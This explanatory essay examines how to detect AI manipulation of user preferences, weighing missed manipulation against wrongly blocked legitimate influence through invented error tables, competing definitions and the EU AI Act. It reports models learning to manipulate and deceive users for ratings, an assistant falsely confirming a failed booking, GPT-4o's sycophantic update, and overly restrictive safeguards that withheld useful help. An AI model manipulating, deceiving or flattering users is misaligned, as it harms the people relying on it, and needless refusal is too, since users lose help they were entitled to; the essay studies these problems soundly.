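# Missed manipulation and blocked legitimate influence: error costs and thresholds in detecting AI manipulation of user preferences

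## Manipulation, legitimate influence and the two kinds of error

AI systems that talk to people, or that choose what people see, change what those people believe and want. Some of that influence is manipulation, which bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning, though philosophers disagree about the exact definition. Some is legitimate and changes a person's mind without wronging them, through evidence, teaching, or help they asked for. A safeguard against manipulation has to tell the two apart, and it errs both by missing some manipulation and by blocking some legitimate influence.

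Two people talk to an AI assistant about money, and both end up wanting something they did not want before. The first is a woman who plans to put her savings into a single speculative fund. The assistant sets out the fund's fees and past losses and compares it with a cheaper, broader one, and she changes her mind. The second is a man who asks about his pension. The assistant falsely tells him that his pension will soon be worthless and that the only safe product goes off sale tonight, and he buys that product.

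*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) begins its definitions of rational persuasion and manipulation with the same clause, that each is likely to convince people to shape, reinforce or change their behaviours, beliefs or preferences. The two differ in the means they use and in how those means affect the person's decision-making. The paper acknowledges that they are hard to separate in practice, and gives the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session.

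A safeguard cannot directly observe whether a user reasoned. It has only the text of the conversation and the user's later behaviour, and the behaviour is a poor guide. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 participants. In the finance task, people split a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one, talked to a model with hidden instructions to favour one of the two, and then split the sum again. Some models were told to use manipulative tactics, while others were told not to invent misinformation or deceive. Both versions persuaded more people to switch to the other fund than static information cards did, and the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant. The manipulative version was, however, better at strengthening the views of people who already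 leaned towards the fund it favoured. Someone who saw only the final allocations would have had little chance of telling which version had produced them.

The text helps more, but honest influence can look similar. The same researchers used a language model to search the conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and false urgency. The pension conversation contains both. But an honest account of how much a speculative fund can lose is also frightening, and some offers do have imminent deadlines.

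### Why systems gain by changing preferences

A preference here is a person's disposition to favour one option over another. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, treated it as the value that a user would get from each item a recommender might show. Researchers can't observe that value directly, so they infer it from people's choices, using an assumption about how people choose. People also hold some preferences as means to satisfying others. The woman with the savings wanted a secure retirement both before and after the conversation, but new beliefs changed which fund she wants as a means to it. A recommender that shows someone angry videos until he develops a taste for them changes a less instrumental preference, and it can do so without making any false statements.

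AI systems can learn to manipulate users without any designer intending it. A recommender is rewarded when people engage, so it can gain by shifting users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy, either because more content exists for them or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. Carroll and colleagues pointed out that an ordinary engagement score puts no value on preference change, so a system that overwrote a user's preferences would look successful as long as the user kept clicking. They added that nobody had yet measured how much this happens in practice. Similarly, a chatbot trained to get a thumbs-up is rewarded for anything that produces one, including flattery and concealment. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on the ratings of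 simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate. When only 2% of the users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from cues in the conversation and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. The researchers built this weakness into the simulated users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that current training on human feedback may teach models to manipulate.

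### Counting the errors

Suppose an assistant holds 1,000 conversations in which it influences somebody's choice. In 50 of them the influence is manipulative and in 950 it is legitimate. A detector reads all 1,000 and flags 135. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Caught manipulation: 40 | Missed manipulation (false negative): 10 | 50 |
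| Legitimate influence | Blocked legitimate influence (false positive): 95 | Legitimate influence left alone: 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are manipulative (here 50 of 1,000, or 5%). Recall is the share of manipulative cases that the detector flags (40 of 50, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that it flags (95 of 950, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are manipulative (40 of 135, or about 30%).

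The false-positive rate, which is the share of legitimate conversations that get flagged, is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong. In this example the detector flags only one legitimate conversation in ten, yet seven of every ten flags are mistakes because legitimate conversations far outnumber manipulative ones. Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from a single row of the table, so they don't change with the mix of conversations, provided the kinds of conversation within each row stay the same. Precision depends on both rows, so it does change with the mix. If only 10 of the 1,000 conversations were manipulative, the same detector would catch 8 of them and block 99 legitimate ones, and its precision would fall to about 7%.

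Real base rates are hard to find, and they vary with the system and its instructions. In the public-policy conversations that Akbulut and colleagues examined, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one manipulative cue when it was instructed to use them, and 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal. Those figures themselves come from a detector. The row labels are no more certain, since "in fact manipulative" means in practice that human raters judged it manipulative. To check their automated judge, Akbulut and colleagues collected 5,401 annotations on 499 model turns from crowd workers, experts and their own team. Any error in such labels affects the recall and precision that a developer reports.

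### Where a verdict is used

A developer can act on a detector's result while training a model, when deciding whether to release it, or while people are using it, and "blocked" means something different in each case.

In training, the verdict changes what the model learns. A developer can subtract a penalty from the reward for suspect influence, or discard the suspect conversation. Williams and colleagues had a second language model give each conversation a harm score from 1 to 5, and discarded everything that scored above 2. In another variant, they kept the rejected conversations and used them as examples of what not to do. Users never see this kind of block, but it makes the model less likely to produce similar replies. If the judge mistakes blunt financial warnings for scare tactics, the woman with the savings gets a vaguer answer, and so does everybody who asks a similar question. Carroll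 and colleagues openly accepted this kind of error. Their method penalises a recommender for moving preferences away from a list of changes that the designer trusts, and since no such list is complete, it will also penalise some safe recommenders. When the judge misses manipulation, the conversation stays in the training data with its thumbs-up and teaches the model to manipulate more.

While people use the system, the verdict concerns one message or one conversation. A filter withholds or replaces the message, so a wrongly blocked user goes without advice she could have used. A warning is milder because the message still arrives, with a note about the tactic in it. "Blocked" then means that the reader discounts the message, and the discount can be large. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants talked to an agent that aimed to shift one of their beliefs, and some of them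 saw its manipulative tactics disclosed during the conversation. Participants moved 15.3 points towards the agent's goal on a 100-point scale without the disclosures and 3.3 points with them, though individuals varied widely in both groups. This measures the benefit of warning people about an agent that was trying to manipulate them, not the harm of a mistaken warning. But if a note on the fund comparison had a similar effect, the woman would probably have kept her speculative fund.

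A release decision applies to a whole model. Google's safety framework sets a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if it could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. A lower alert threshold is meant to give early warning. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a persuasion test on 610 people, some of whom chatted with a model instructed to persuade them while the rest read flashcards. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly better at changing minds, the measure Google mainly relies on here. The results were not close to the alert threshold, and Google judged the model acceptable to deploy. Google also called this critical capability level exploratory.

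Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an alert would have led to a closer assessment and a response plan, not an automatic ban. The plan usually adds safeguards, but if the risk still looks acceptable and the critical level distant, it may include moving the alert threshold itself. "Blocked" at this stage can therefore mean a delay, a release with restrictions, or no release. A mistaken block holds back all the model's useful conversations along with the harmful ones. The false-positive rate is also hard to estimate, because a company releases only a handful of major models a year.

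At least one miss is well documented. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that proved markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Whether all of that counts as manipulation depends on the definition, but it is the kind of behaviour one would expect from rewarding a model for approval. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, which probably weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the launch, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing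 the rollout.

### Moving the threshold

A detector usually produces a score rather than a yes or no, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the safeguard acts, such as the 2 out of 5 that Williams and colleagues picked. The scores of manipulative and legitimate conversations overlap. If a detector reacts to alarming language, the warning about the speculative fund may well score higher than a gentle but dishonest sales pitch, and then no threshold classifies both correctly.

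The table below continues the example of 1,000 conversations. Its first three rows show the same detector at three different thresholds, assuming its scores form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for each kind of conversation.

| | Manipulation caught (of 50) | Manipulation missed | Legitimate influence blocked (of 950) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 45 | 5 | 190 | 19% |
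| Middle threshold | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| High threshold | 26 | 24 | 19 | 58% |
| Better detector | 45 | 5 | 38 | 54% |

Raising the threshold always blocks fewer legitimate conversations and misses more manipulation, but the ratio between the two changes. Moving from the low to the middle threshold spares 19 legitimate conversations for each additional miss, while moving from the middle to the high threshold spares only about five. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is compared with a block, which can't be determined from the detector's properties.

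Both kinds of error are less common in the bottom row than in the middle row. Achieving this requires a detector that separates the two kinds of conversation more cleanly, which usually takes more information. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, one assistant learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had returned an error. The users could not see the tool's output. A detector that reads only the messages can't see it either, so the lie looks like an ordinary confirmation. A detector that also has the tool's log can catch the lie without flagging every honest confirmation.

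After withdrawing its update, OpenAI made both kinds of change. It committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions even when user trials look good. This lowers the threshold for blocking a launch and will presumably delay some models that were fine. OpenAI also began adding specific tests for sycophancy to its release process, which previously had none.

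## Where manipulation ends and legitimate influence begins

The 1,000 conversations in the earlier example were already sorted into 50 manipulative ones and 950 legitimate ones. Sorting real conversations requires a definition of manipulation, and changing the definition changes the error counts even if the detector flags the same conversations. Suppose the product that the man bought in his panic about his pension turns out to be decent and cheap. Even if they agree on all the facts, someone who defines manipulation by its methods will say the detector was right to flag the conversation, because the assistant lied to him, while someone who reserves the word for influence that does serious harm will call the flag a false positive.

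Researchers and legislators have defined manipulation by how the influence works, what harm it does, how far it moves people from where they would otherwise have ended up, and whether people wanted that kind of change.

### Four definitions

Process definitions identify manipulation by how the influence works. El-Sayed and colleagues call a generative AI system's output manipulative if it meets three conditions. First, it is likely to change or reinforce what people do, believe or want, as rational persuasion also is. Second, it does this by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts for deciding quickly) or by misrepresenting information. Third, it is likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of people's decision-making. Rational persuasion instead uses relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

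An earlier definition by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, which El-Sayed and colleagues quote, is narrower. It requires the influence to be intentional and covert, and to exploit weaknesses in the person's decision-making. El-Sayed and colleagues' own three conditions don't require intent or covertness, which matters because intent is hard to establish in a trained model and some philosophers deny that manipulation has to be covert. Following the philosopher Robert Noggle, they also treat manipulation as a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it is wrong in itself but can be outweighed by other considerations, so the man with the pension has a complaint even if he ends up richer.

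The outcome definition comes from Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
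- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The second condition concerns process, so Article 5 does not test outcomes alone. A test of outcomes alone could count honest persuasion as manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give an example in which one person uses good reasons to persuade another to give a child a nutritious meal, and neither knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The outcome is terrible, but nobody has manipulated anybody. Under the fourth condition, however, Article 5 does not prohibit manipulation without significant harm, no matter how crude the technique.

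Under the departure definition, the suspect part of a preference change is the part that would not have happened without the system. The comparison is with how the person would have developed anyway, not with how they were before, because tastes change even without the system. Researchers have to choose what "without the system" means, and *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes two choices. Everitt and colleagues imagined a world in which the user never encountered the recommender. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, in their 2022 work on recommenders, imagined a user who sees a random selection of items.

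Ashton and Franklin defend the fourth definition, which judges influence by what people want their own preferences to be. They distinguish several such wants. A meta-preference is a preference about a current preference, as when someone enjoys a film but wishes he didn't. A conative preference is about one's future preferences. For example, one of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. A person can have a meta-preference without the matching conative preference, since someone with a guilty pleasure may not want to lose it. A preference-change preference is about what causes the change. Most people are glad to change through learning and experience, but object when an outside party deliberately changes them without permission. Ashton and Franklin suggest that manipulation is this deliberate change without permission, and that it remains manipulation even if the target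 sees it happening.

They argue against the departure definition. Some users like the way a recommender has changed them. A comparison with life without the recommender will show a departure, but it won't show whether the user welcomes the change, because it contains only information about causes. "Causal analysis alone won't cut it," they write, and a designer also has to find out what users want to become.

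### The same five cases under each definition

The first case comes from Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

- **Alice** has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any request for fast food that she makes in future. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries satisfies her more than reminding her to eat well, so it soothes them. Later she tells it to forget the rule, and she enjoys her burgers without guilt.
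- **The tutor** is an AI system that chooses good problems and explains them patiently. Its pupil only wanted to pass an exam, and comes away with a lasting taste for mathematics.
- **The warning** is a chatbot's true account of what smoking does to the lungs. It frightens a smoker, and she decides to stop.
- **The flattery** concerns a man who has decided to put his savings into a restaurant. The plan is poor, and a chatbot tells him that it is brilliant. He would have gone ahead anyway.
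- **The feed** has few silent films and an endless supply of cookery clips. Over a year it moves a user's taste from the films to the clips.

The table shows whether each case counts as manipulation.

| | By process | By outcome (Article 5) | By departure | By the person's own preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes, if the soothing misled her | Yes, if it misled her and serious harm to her health is likely | Yes | Yes by her earlier wishes, no by her later ones |
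| The tutor | No | No | Yes | No, if the pupil welcomes the change |
| The warning | No | No | Yes | No, unless she had asked for no warnings |
| The flattery | Yes | No, since he would have gone ahead anyway | No, for the same reason | Yes, if he wanted honest advice |
| The feed | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes, unless she wanted her taste to change |

The four definitions disagree on every row. Under the departure definition, the tutor and the warning count as manipulation simply because they worked. Whether the warning counts also depends on facts unrelated to the chatbot. If the smoker's doctor was going to tell her the same thing a week later, she would have stopped anyway, and the departure almost disappears.

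Judged by process, the warning is legitimate, although it works partly through fear. El-Sayed and colleagues use the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between influence that bypasses reason, by operating outside a person's awareness, and influence that counters reason, by stirring up emotions or desires that go against the person's own judgement. Fear proportionate to the danger does neither. El-Sayed and colleagues also cite work arguing that emotional considerations can properly inform a rational decision.

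The flattery reverses the pattern. It is manipulation under the process definition, because the chatbot misrepresents the plan and that definition covers influence that reinforces a preference as well as influence that changes one. The departure definition does not cover it, because nothing differs from what would have happened without the chatbot. Article 5 probably does not cover it either, however large the loss, because its third condition requires a decision that the man would not otherwise have taken, and he had already decided. If he had been wavering, the flattery could have fallen under both the departure definition and Article 5.

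The process definition gives no clear answer for the feed because the feed makes no claims to examine. The feed arguably exploits people's tendency to like what they encounter often, but radio stations do this too. In a similar case, the Commission considers an online music platform unlikely to do significant harm if it infers listeners' moods and picks songs to match, while avoiding too many depressing ones. Only the departure definition clearly classifies the feed as manipulation. The user's own preferences may support the same answer, but finding out requires asking her.

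Alice's satisfaction doesn't show whether the assistant manipulated her. It persuaded her rationally if it told her accurately that an occasional burger would do her no harm, but it manipulated her if it played down a real danger. Carroll and colleagues begin with a simpler version in which she changes her mind, and they don't specify what part the assistant played. If it played none, a detector has no influence to judge, but the assistant still has to decide whether to honour her old request or her new one.

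### Objections and replies

Critics of the process definition can object that it relies on a standard of good reasoning, and psychologists disagree about what that standard is. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people do not choose as expected utility theory assumes. Gigerenzer has argued that under uncertainty, intuition and simple heuristics often lead to better decisions than long analysis. If sensible people decide by heuristics all the time, nearly all effective communication relies on one. A doctor who says that one patient in ten dies, rather than that nine in ten survive, makes use of the fact that people give more weight to losses than to gains.

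Under the third condition, playing on a heuristic counts as manipulation only if it is likely to make the decision worse, and the doctor's phrasing may make it better. This is a good reply in principle, but someone must still judge how much fear a given risk deserves, and two careful raters may disagree. A common shortcut is to search for cues such as fear and urgency, as in the Google DeepMind experiments. A detector that does this checks for something like the second condition but not the third, so it will tend to block statements that are frightening but true.

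One objection to the departure definition is that life without the system has no special moral standing. A smoker who never talks to the chatbot is still influenced by friends who smoke, and by other feeds and advertisers competing for her attention. Using her life without the chatbot as the baseline protects whatever influences reached her first. One reply is that a departure is only a reason to look more closely. Estimating one requires no theory of rationality or harm, and a designer can do it even for a feed that makes no statements of its own. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues accepted extra false positives, which is defensible if it improves safety, but the flattery case shows that a detector this cautious can still miss some manipulation.

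Ashton and Franklin admit that the definition based on the person's own preferences has a different weakness. A recommender that had to respect its users' meta-preferences could change those too, so that users would welcome all the changes it was trying to make. They say nobody knows how easy this would be. Meta-preferences are, however, more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant on the corner may change what someone wants for lunch, but it won't change her wish to be healthy. Ashton and Franklin also propose asking for consent beforehand, and compare this to film classification, which tells viewers what is in a film before they watch it. A recommender could also show a user what it has inferred about her, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and let her reject the inference.

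Both replies have limits. Ashton and Franklin give chronic illness as an example of an experience that can change even a person's meta-preferences, and Alice's health problems might change hers. Meaningful consent also requires the system to predict what a recommendation will do to a particular user, whereas film classifiers only describe the content and leave viewers to judge how it will affect them. Many people also have no view about what they should come to like. The tutor's pupil had probably never considered whether he wanted to enjoy mathematics, and a rule requiring his prior consent would have blocked the best thing the tutor did for him.

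### When the person approves afterwards

Whether Alice thinks she was manipulated depends on when she is asked, so asking her doesn't settle the case. Once the assistant has soothed her, she approves of what it did. Had she been told the outcome on the day she made the rule, she might have been horrified. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, "final Alice" endorses an influence that "initial Alice" would call manipulative, and both are the same competent adult.

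In their second example, an AI system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Bob currently wants never to see such material, even if he were to become a believer. If he became a believer, he would always want to see it, even if he later stopped believing. The two versions of Bob disagree about what he should see in both situations, so neither is neutral.

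Most readers will side with the first Bob, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence may look desirable in a different story with the same logical structure. The tutor's pupil fits that structure if he at first wanted nothing to do with mathematics beyond the exam and afterwards would hate to lose it. He approves of the tutor just as the converted Bob approves of the feed. Approval afterwards therefore can't be what makes the tutor's influence legitimate, because it would make the conspiracy feed's influence legitimate too.

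Always deferring to a person's earlier preferences also fails. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy its user, Charlie, as he was at the start. If Charlie initially approved of his own unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot would probably encourage them, even if he would have come to question them without its help. They also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet and his assistant could motivate him to become one. Once he lived as a poet, he would be averse to it and regret a change he had approved of beforehand, but it is hard to say that the assistant would have wronged him by helping.

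Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single rule about whose preferences count will work everywhere, though they note that people help one another acceptably without one. A partial solution is to combine endorsement with process by asking whether the person still approves of the change after learning how it came about. The pupil can learn everything about the tutor's methods and still like mathematics. Alice might feel differently about her burgers if she learned that the assistant had soothed her because soothed users are more satisfied. The test works less well for Bob, who may now believe that the feed was right to show him the truth. So a person's informed approval is evidence that the influence was legitimate, but it is weaker evidence the more the influence has altered the person's judgement.

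A thumbs-up or a satisfied answer in a survey is an endorsement after the fact, and successful manipulation produces those too. If developers use such ratings to label conversations as legitimate, they will mislabel the cases where manipulation worked best.

### How the European Commission draws the line

The Commission published its guidelines on prohibited AI practices on 4 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that they are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the Commission enacted the guidelines in July 2025 and may update them in light of practical experience. The main later addition concerns a different prohibition, a ban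 on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which took effect in December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on applying this ban.

The European Commission places lawful persuasion outside Article 5 and distinguishes it from manipulation mainly by openness. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but the system must be open about its aims and give people accurate, relevant information they can evaluate. Manipulation is usually covert and often exploits psychological weaknesses or biases. The Commission also considers whose interests the influence serves. Its example of persuasion is a system that analyses customers' emotions, with their knowledge, to give them better support. Its example of manipulation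 is a system that secretly infers when a shopper is most likely to buy and offers products at higher prices at that moment.

Consent can change whether a technique counts as manipulation. The Commission describes a language-learning system that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn faster, and says this is not manipulation if the system operates transparently and people freely agree to use it. This is very close to what Ashton and Franklin ask for. A practice is also more likely to count as persuasion if it complies with other laws, such as data protection rules on transparency. Ordinary advertising is not manipulative in itself. The criterion about interests seems the weakest, because an honest salesman may care only about his commission and his customers may still buy for good reasons.

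The prohibition can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The Commission says that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because such techniques can game reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that the prohibition can cover both cases. One of its examples is a well-being chatbot that its provider built to promote healthy habits, but which exploits individual vulnerabilities and urges users to exercise excessively without rest or water. The system is unlawful if some users could be expected to follow that advice and suffer a heart attack, and the provider took no suitable precautions. The Commission does not count manipulative behaviour as purposeful if it is incidental and the provider has taken appropriate precautions against likely serious harm.

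### What a high harm bar lets through

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the Commission considers how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally fall short of the threshold, and so does the discomfort of giving up cigarettes. A therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer its users away from smoking is outside the prohibition, because the benefit to their health outweighs the stress of quitting. Article 5 therefore treats this chatbot the same as the one that gave the smoker a true warning, although the process definition counts only the subliminal one as manipulation.

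Anyone who accepts Noggle's view will object that people have a claim not to be manipulated, even when the manipulation benefits them. Scale is also a problem, because a feed could shift the tastes of ten million people without significantly harming any of them. The Commission counts the number of people affected, but it also requires the effects on individuals to be material and significant in every case, so even a large number of trivial harms would not add up to a violation.

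The answer to both objections is that Europe has other rules against manipulation besides Article 5. A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission says that a prohibition this severe should be read narrowly. Consumer law does not require significant harm, and the Digital Services Act separately bans interface designs that mislead or coerce the users of online platforms. This arrangement is reasonable for commercial influence, but it leaves less protection elsewhere. A chatbot that gradually turns a user against a friend, without selling anything or doing serious harm, might well fall outside all three laws.

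Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 conversations are manipulative under the process definition, but only 5 of those also clear the harm bar and meet Article 5's other conditions. (The 5 is invented, like the other numbers.) A perfect Article 5 detector would flag only those 5. Judged by the process definition, it would block no legitimate influence but miss 45 of the 50 manipulative conversations. A perfect departure detector would instead flag nearly all 1,000 conversations, including most of the 950 legitimate ones, because the assistant influenced somebody's choice in every conversation.

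An outcome test with a high harm bar therefore misses more manipulation but blocks less legitimate influence. In Article 5 the harm condition is added to the conditions on technique and distortion, so it can only narrow the prohibition, and a higher bar narrows it further. The definition also changes the precision of the imperfect detector from the first section. Of its 135 flags, 40 were correct by the process definition but at most 5 were correct by Article 5, so its precision falls from about 30% to less than 4%.

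The law sets a lower threshold for systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A separate prohibition, Article 5(1)(b), covers these systems even if they have not appreciably impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission adds that a risk of harm that is acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children, and it recommends precaution in uncertain cases. For a chatbot that children use, the law therefore allows fewer missed cases of manipulation, even if providers block more harmless influence as a result.

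## What each error costs, and to whom

European law is stricter about AI systems that exploit children because manipulation tends to do children more harm. Every threshold depends on some judgement of this kind about how bad each error is. A cost matrix sets the judgement out by giving a cost to each combination of case and action:

| | Safeguard acts | Safeguard does not act |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 0 | C_M, the cost of a miss |
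| Legitimate influence | C_B, the cost of a block | 0 |

The zeros are a simplification, because catching manipulation has costs too. A filter that stops a fitness coach's message for shaming a client also stops the sound advice in it. C_M is therefore how much worse it is to let manipulation through than to stop it, and C_B is how much worse it is to stop legitimate influence than to let it through. The total cost of a policy is the number of misses times C_M plus the number of wrongful blocks times C_B. A developer can rank two thresholds using only their error counts and the ratio C_M/C_B.

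For the invented detector and its 1,000 conversations, the middle threshold results in the least harm if one miss is as bad as ten blocks. Its 10 misses and 95 blocks are then as bad as 195 blocks, compared with 240 for the low threshold and 259 for the high one. If a miss is only as bad as one block, the high threshold results in much less harm than the other two.

### Older reasoning about unequal errors

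The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists have to make value judgements to accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and leave decisions to others. A detector can report a probability too, but somebody still has to decide what happens to each message, and that person makes the kind of value judgement Rudner described, even if they think of it as tuning the detector.

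William Blackstone wrote in 1769 that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer", which makes a wrongful conviction at least ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. If the same ratio applies to manipulation, missing a manipulative conversation is at most a tenth as bad as blocking a legitimate one, and the invented detector is not worth switching on. Even at the high threshold, its errors do as much harm as 21.4 wrongful blocks, whereas letting all 50 manipulative conversations through does as much harm as 5.

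Blackstone's ratio doesn't transfer easily to manipulation detection. Unlike a conviction, a block usually takes away an answer rather than a person's liberty. A filter can also prevent the harm, while a criminal trial comes after the crime. An AI system has no right to be acquitted, and both errors harm users, so the state's special duty to the accused doesn't settle which error is worse.

### Harm from missed manipulation

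The most direct harm comes from what the person does as a result of the manipulation. The man with the pension may lose money on a product he would not otherwise have bought, and any wrong in the manipulation itself is in addition to that loss.

The harm from OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o is harder to measure. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and acknowledged that such flattery raised concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, but it did not estimate how many people were affected. Two days after completing the rollout, the company saw that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The full rollback then took about 24 hours. It could not undo any decisions people had already made on the new model's advice.

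Even a low rate of harm affects many people at this scale. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. At a hypothetical rate of one in 100,000, the update would have pushed 5,000 of them into a decision they regretted.

Harm can also build up over many conversations. A companion chatbot that speaks a little less warmly of a user's friend each evening might never send a message that a filter would block. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations had worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but that the company had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy.

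### Benefits lost to blocks

If a safeguard blocks the comparison of funds, the woman with the savings keeps a worse investment. She also loses the chance to learn how fund fees work, which would have helped her with later decisions.

OpenAI has acknowledged a problem of this kind. On 14 October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI* quotes him as saying that this made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". Altman defended the caution because the issue was serious, and said new tools would let OpenAI safely relax the restrictions in most cases.

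The post gave no figures for what users had lost or for the harm that OpenAI had prevented. Some of the lost enjoyment presumably came from a less friendly tone rather than from blocked influence. Senator Josh Hawley disputed that ChatGPT had been restrictive at all. In a reply quoted by Sherwood News, he accused ChatGPT of recommending that children harm and kill themselves. Hawley and the frustrated users could both be right, because a poorly targeted restriction can annoy most users and still fail to protect the few it is meant for.

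*Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Altman also announced that ChatGPT would produce erotica for verified adults, which he framed as an effort to "treat adult users like adults". The same principle applies to advice. When a woman asks for a frank opinion of her finances and gets only a list of cautions, the developer has treated her as someone who can't handle one. This treatment is open to the same objection as manipulation, even if she would have ignored the advice.

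A developer may prefer its model to say nothing on contested subjects. If the developer penalises emotive or persuasive answers about vaccines, elections and religion during training, the model learns to avoid those subjects, and users will rely more on sources without that safeguard.

### What the conspiracy-belief experiments measured

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides some of the best evidence on this lost benefit. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group then discussed the theory with the model, which was instructed to talk them out of it. The others discussed an unrelated topic with the model. The conversations had three rounds and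 lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. After the conversation in the first experiment, 27.4% of the treated group rated their theory below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The researchers found no significant further change in the treated group's beliefs ten days or two months later.

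Those are the figures as first published in *Science*, which later issued an expression of concern. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Their corrected archive of September 2026, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, bases its primary analyses on 2,044 people, rather than the 2,190 in the original abstract, and still shows a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months.

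Two further experiments, with 2,193 participants in all, looked for the cause of the effect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature of the conversation at a time:

| Conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.9 |
| Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
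| AI told to be brief (about half the words) | 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence and argument was clearly weaker than the standard one. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so the other versions may also have been slightly weaker.

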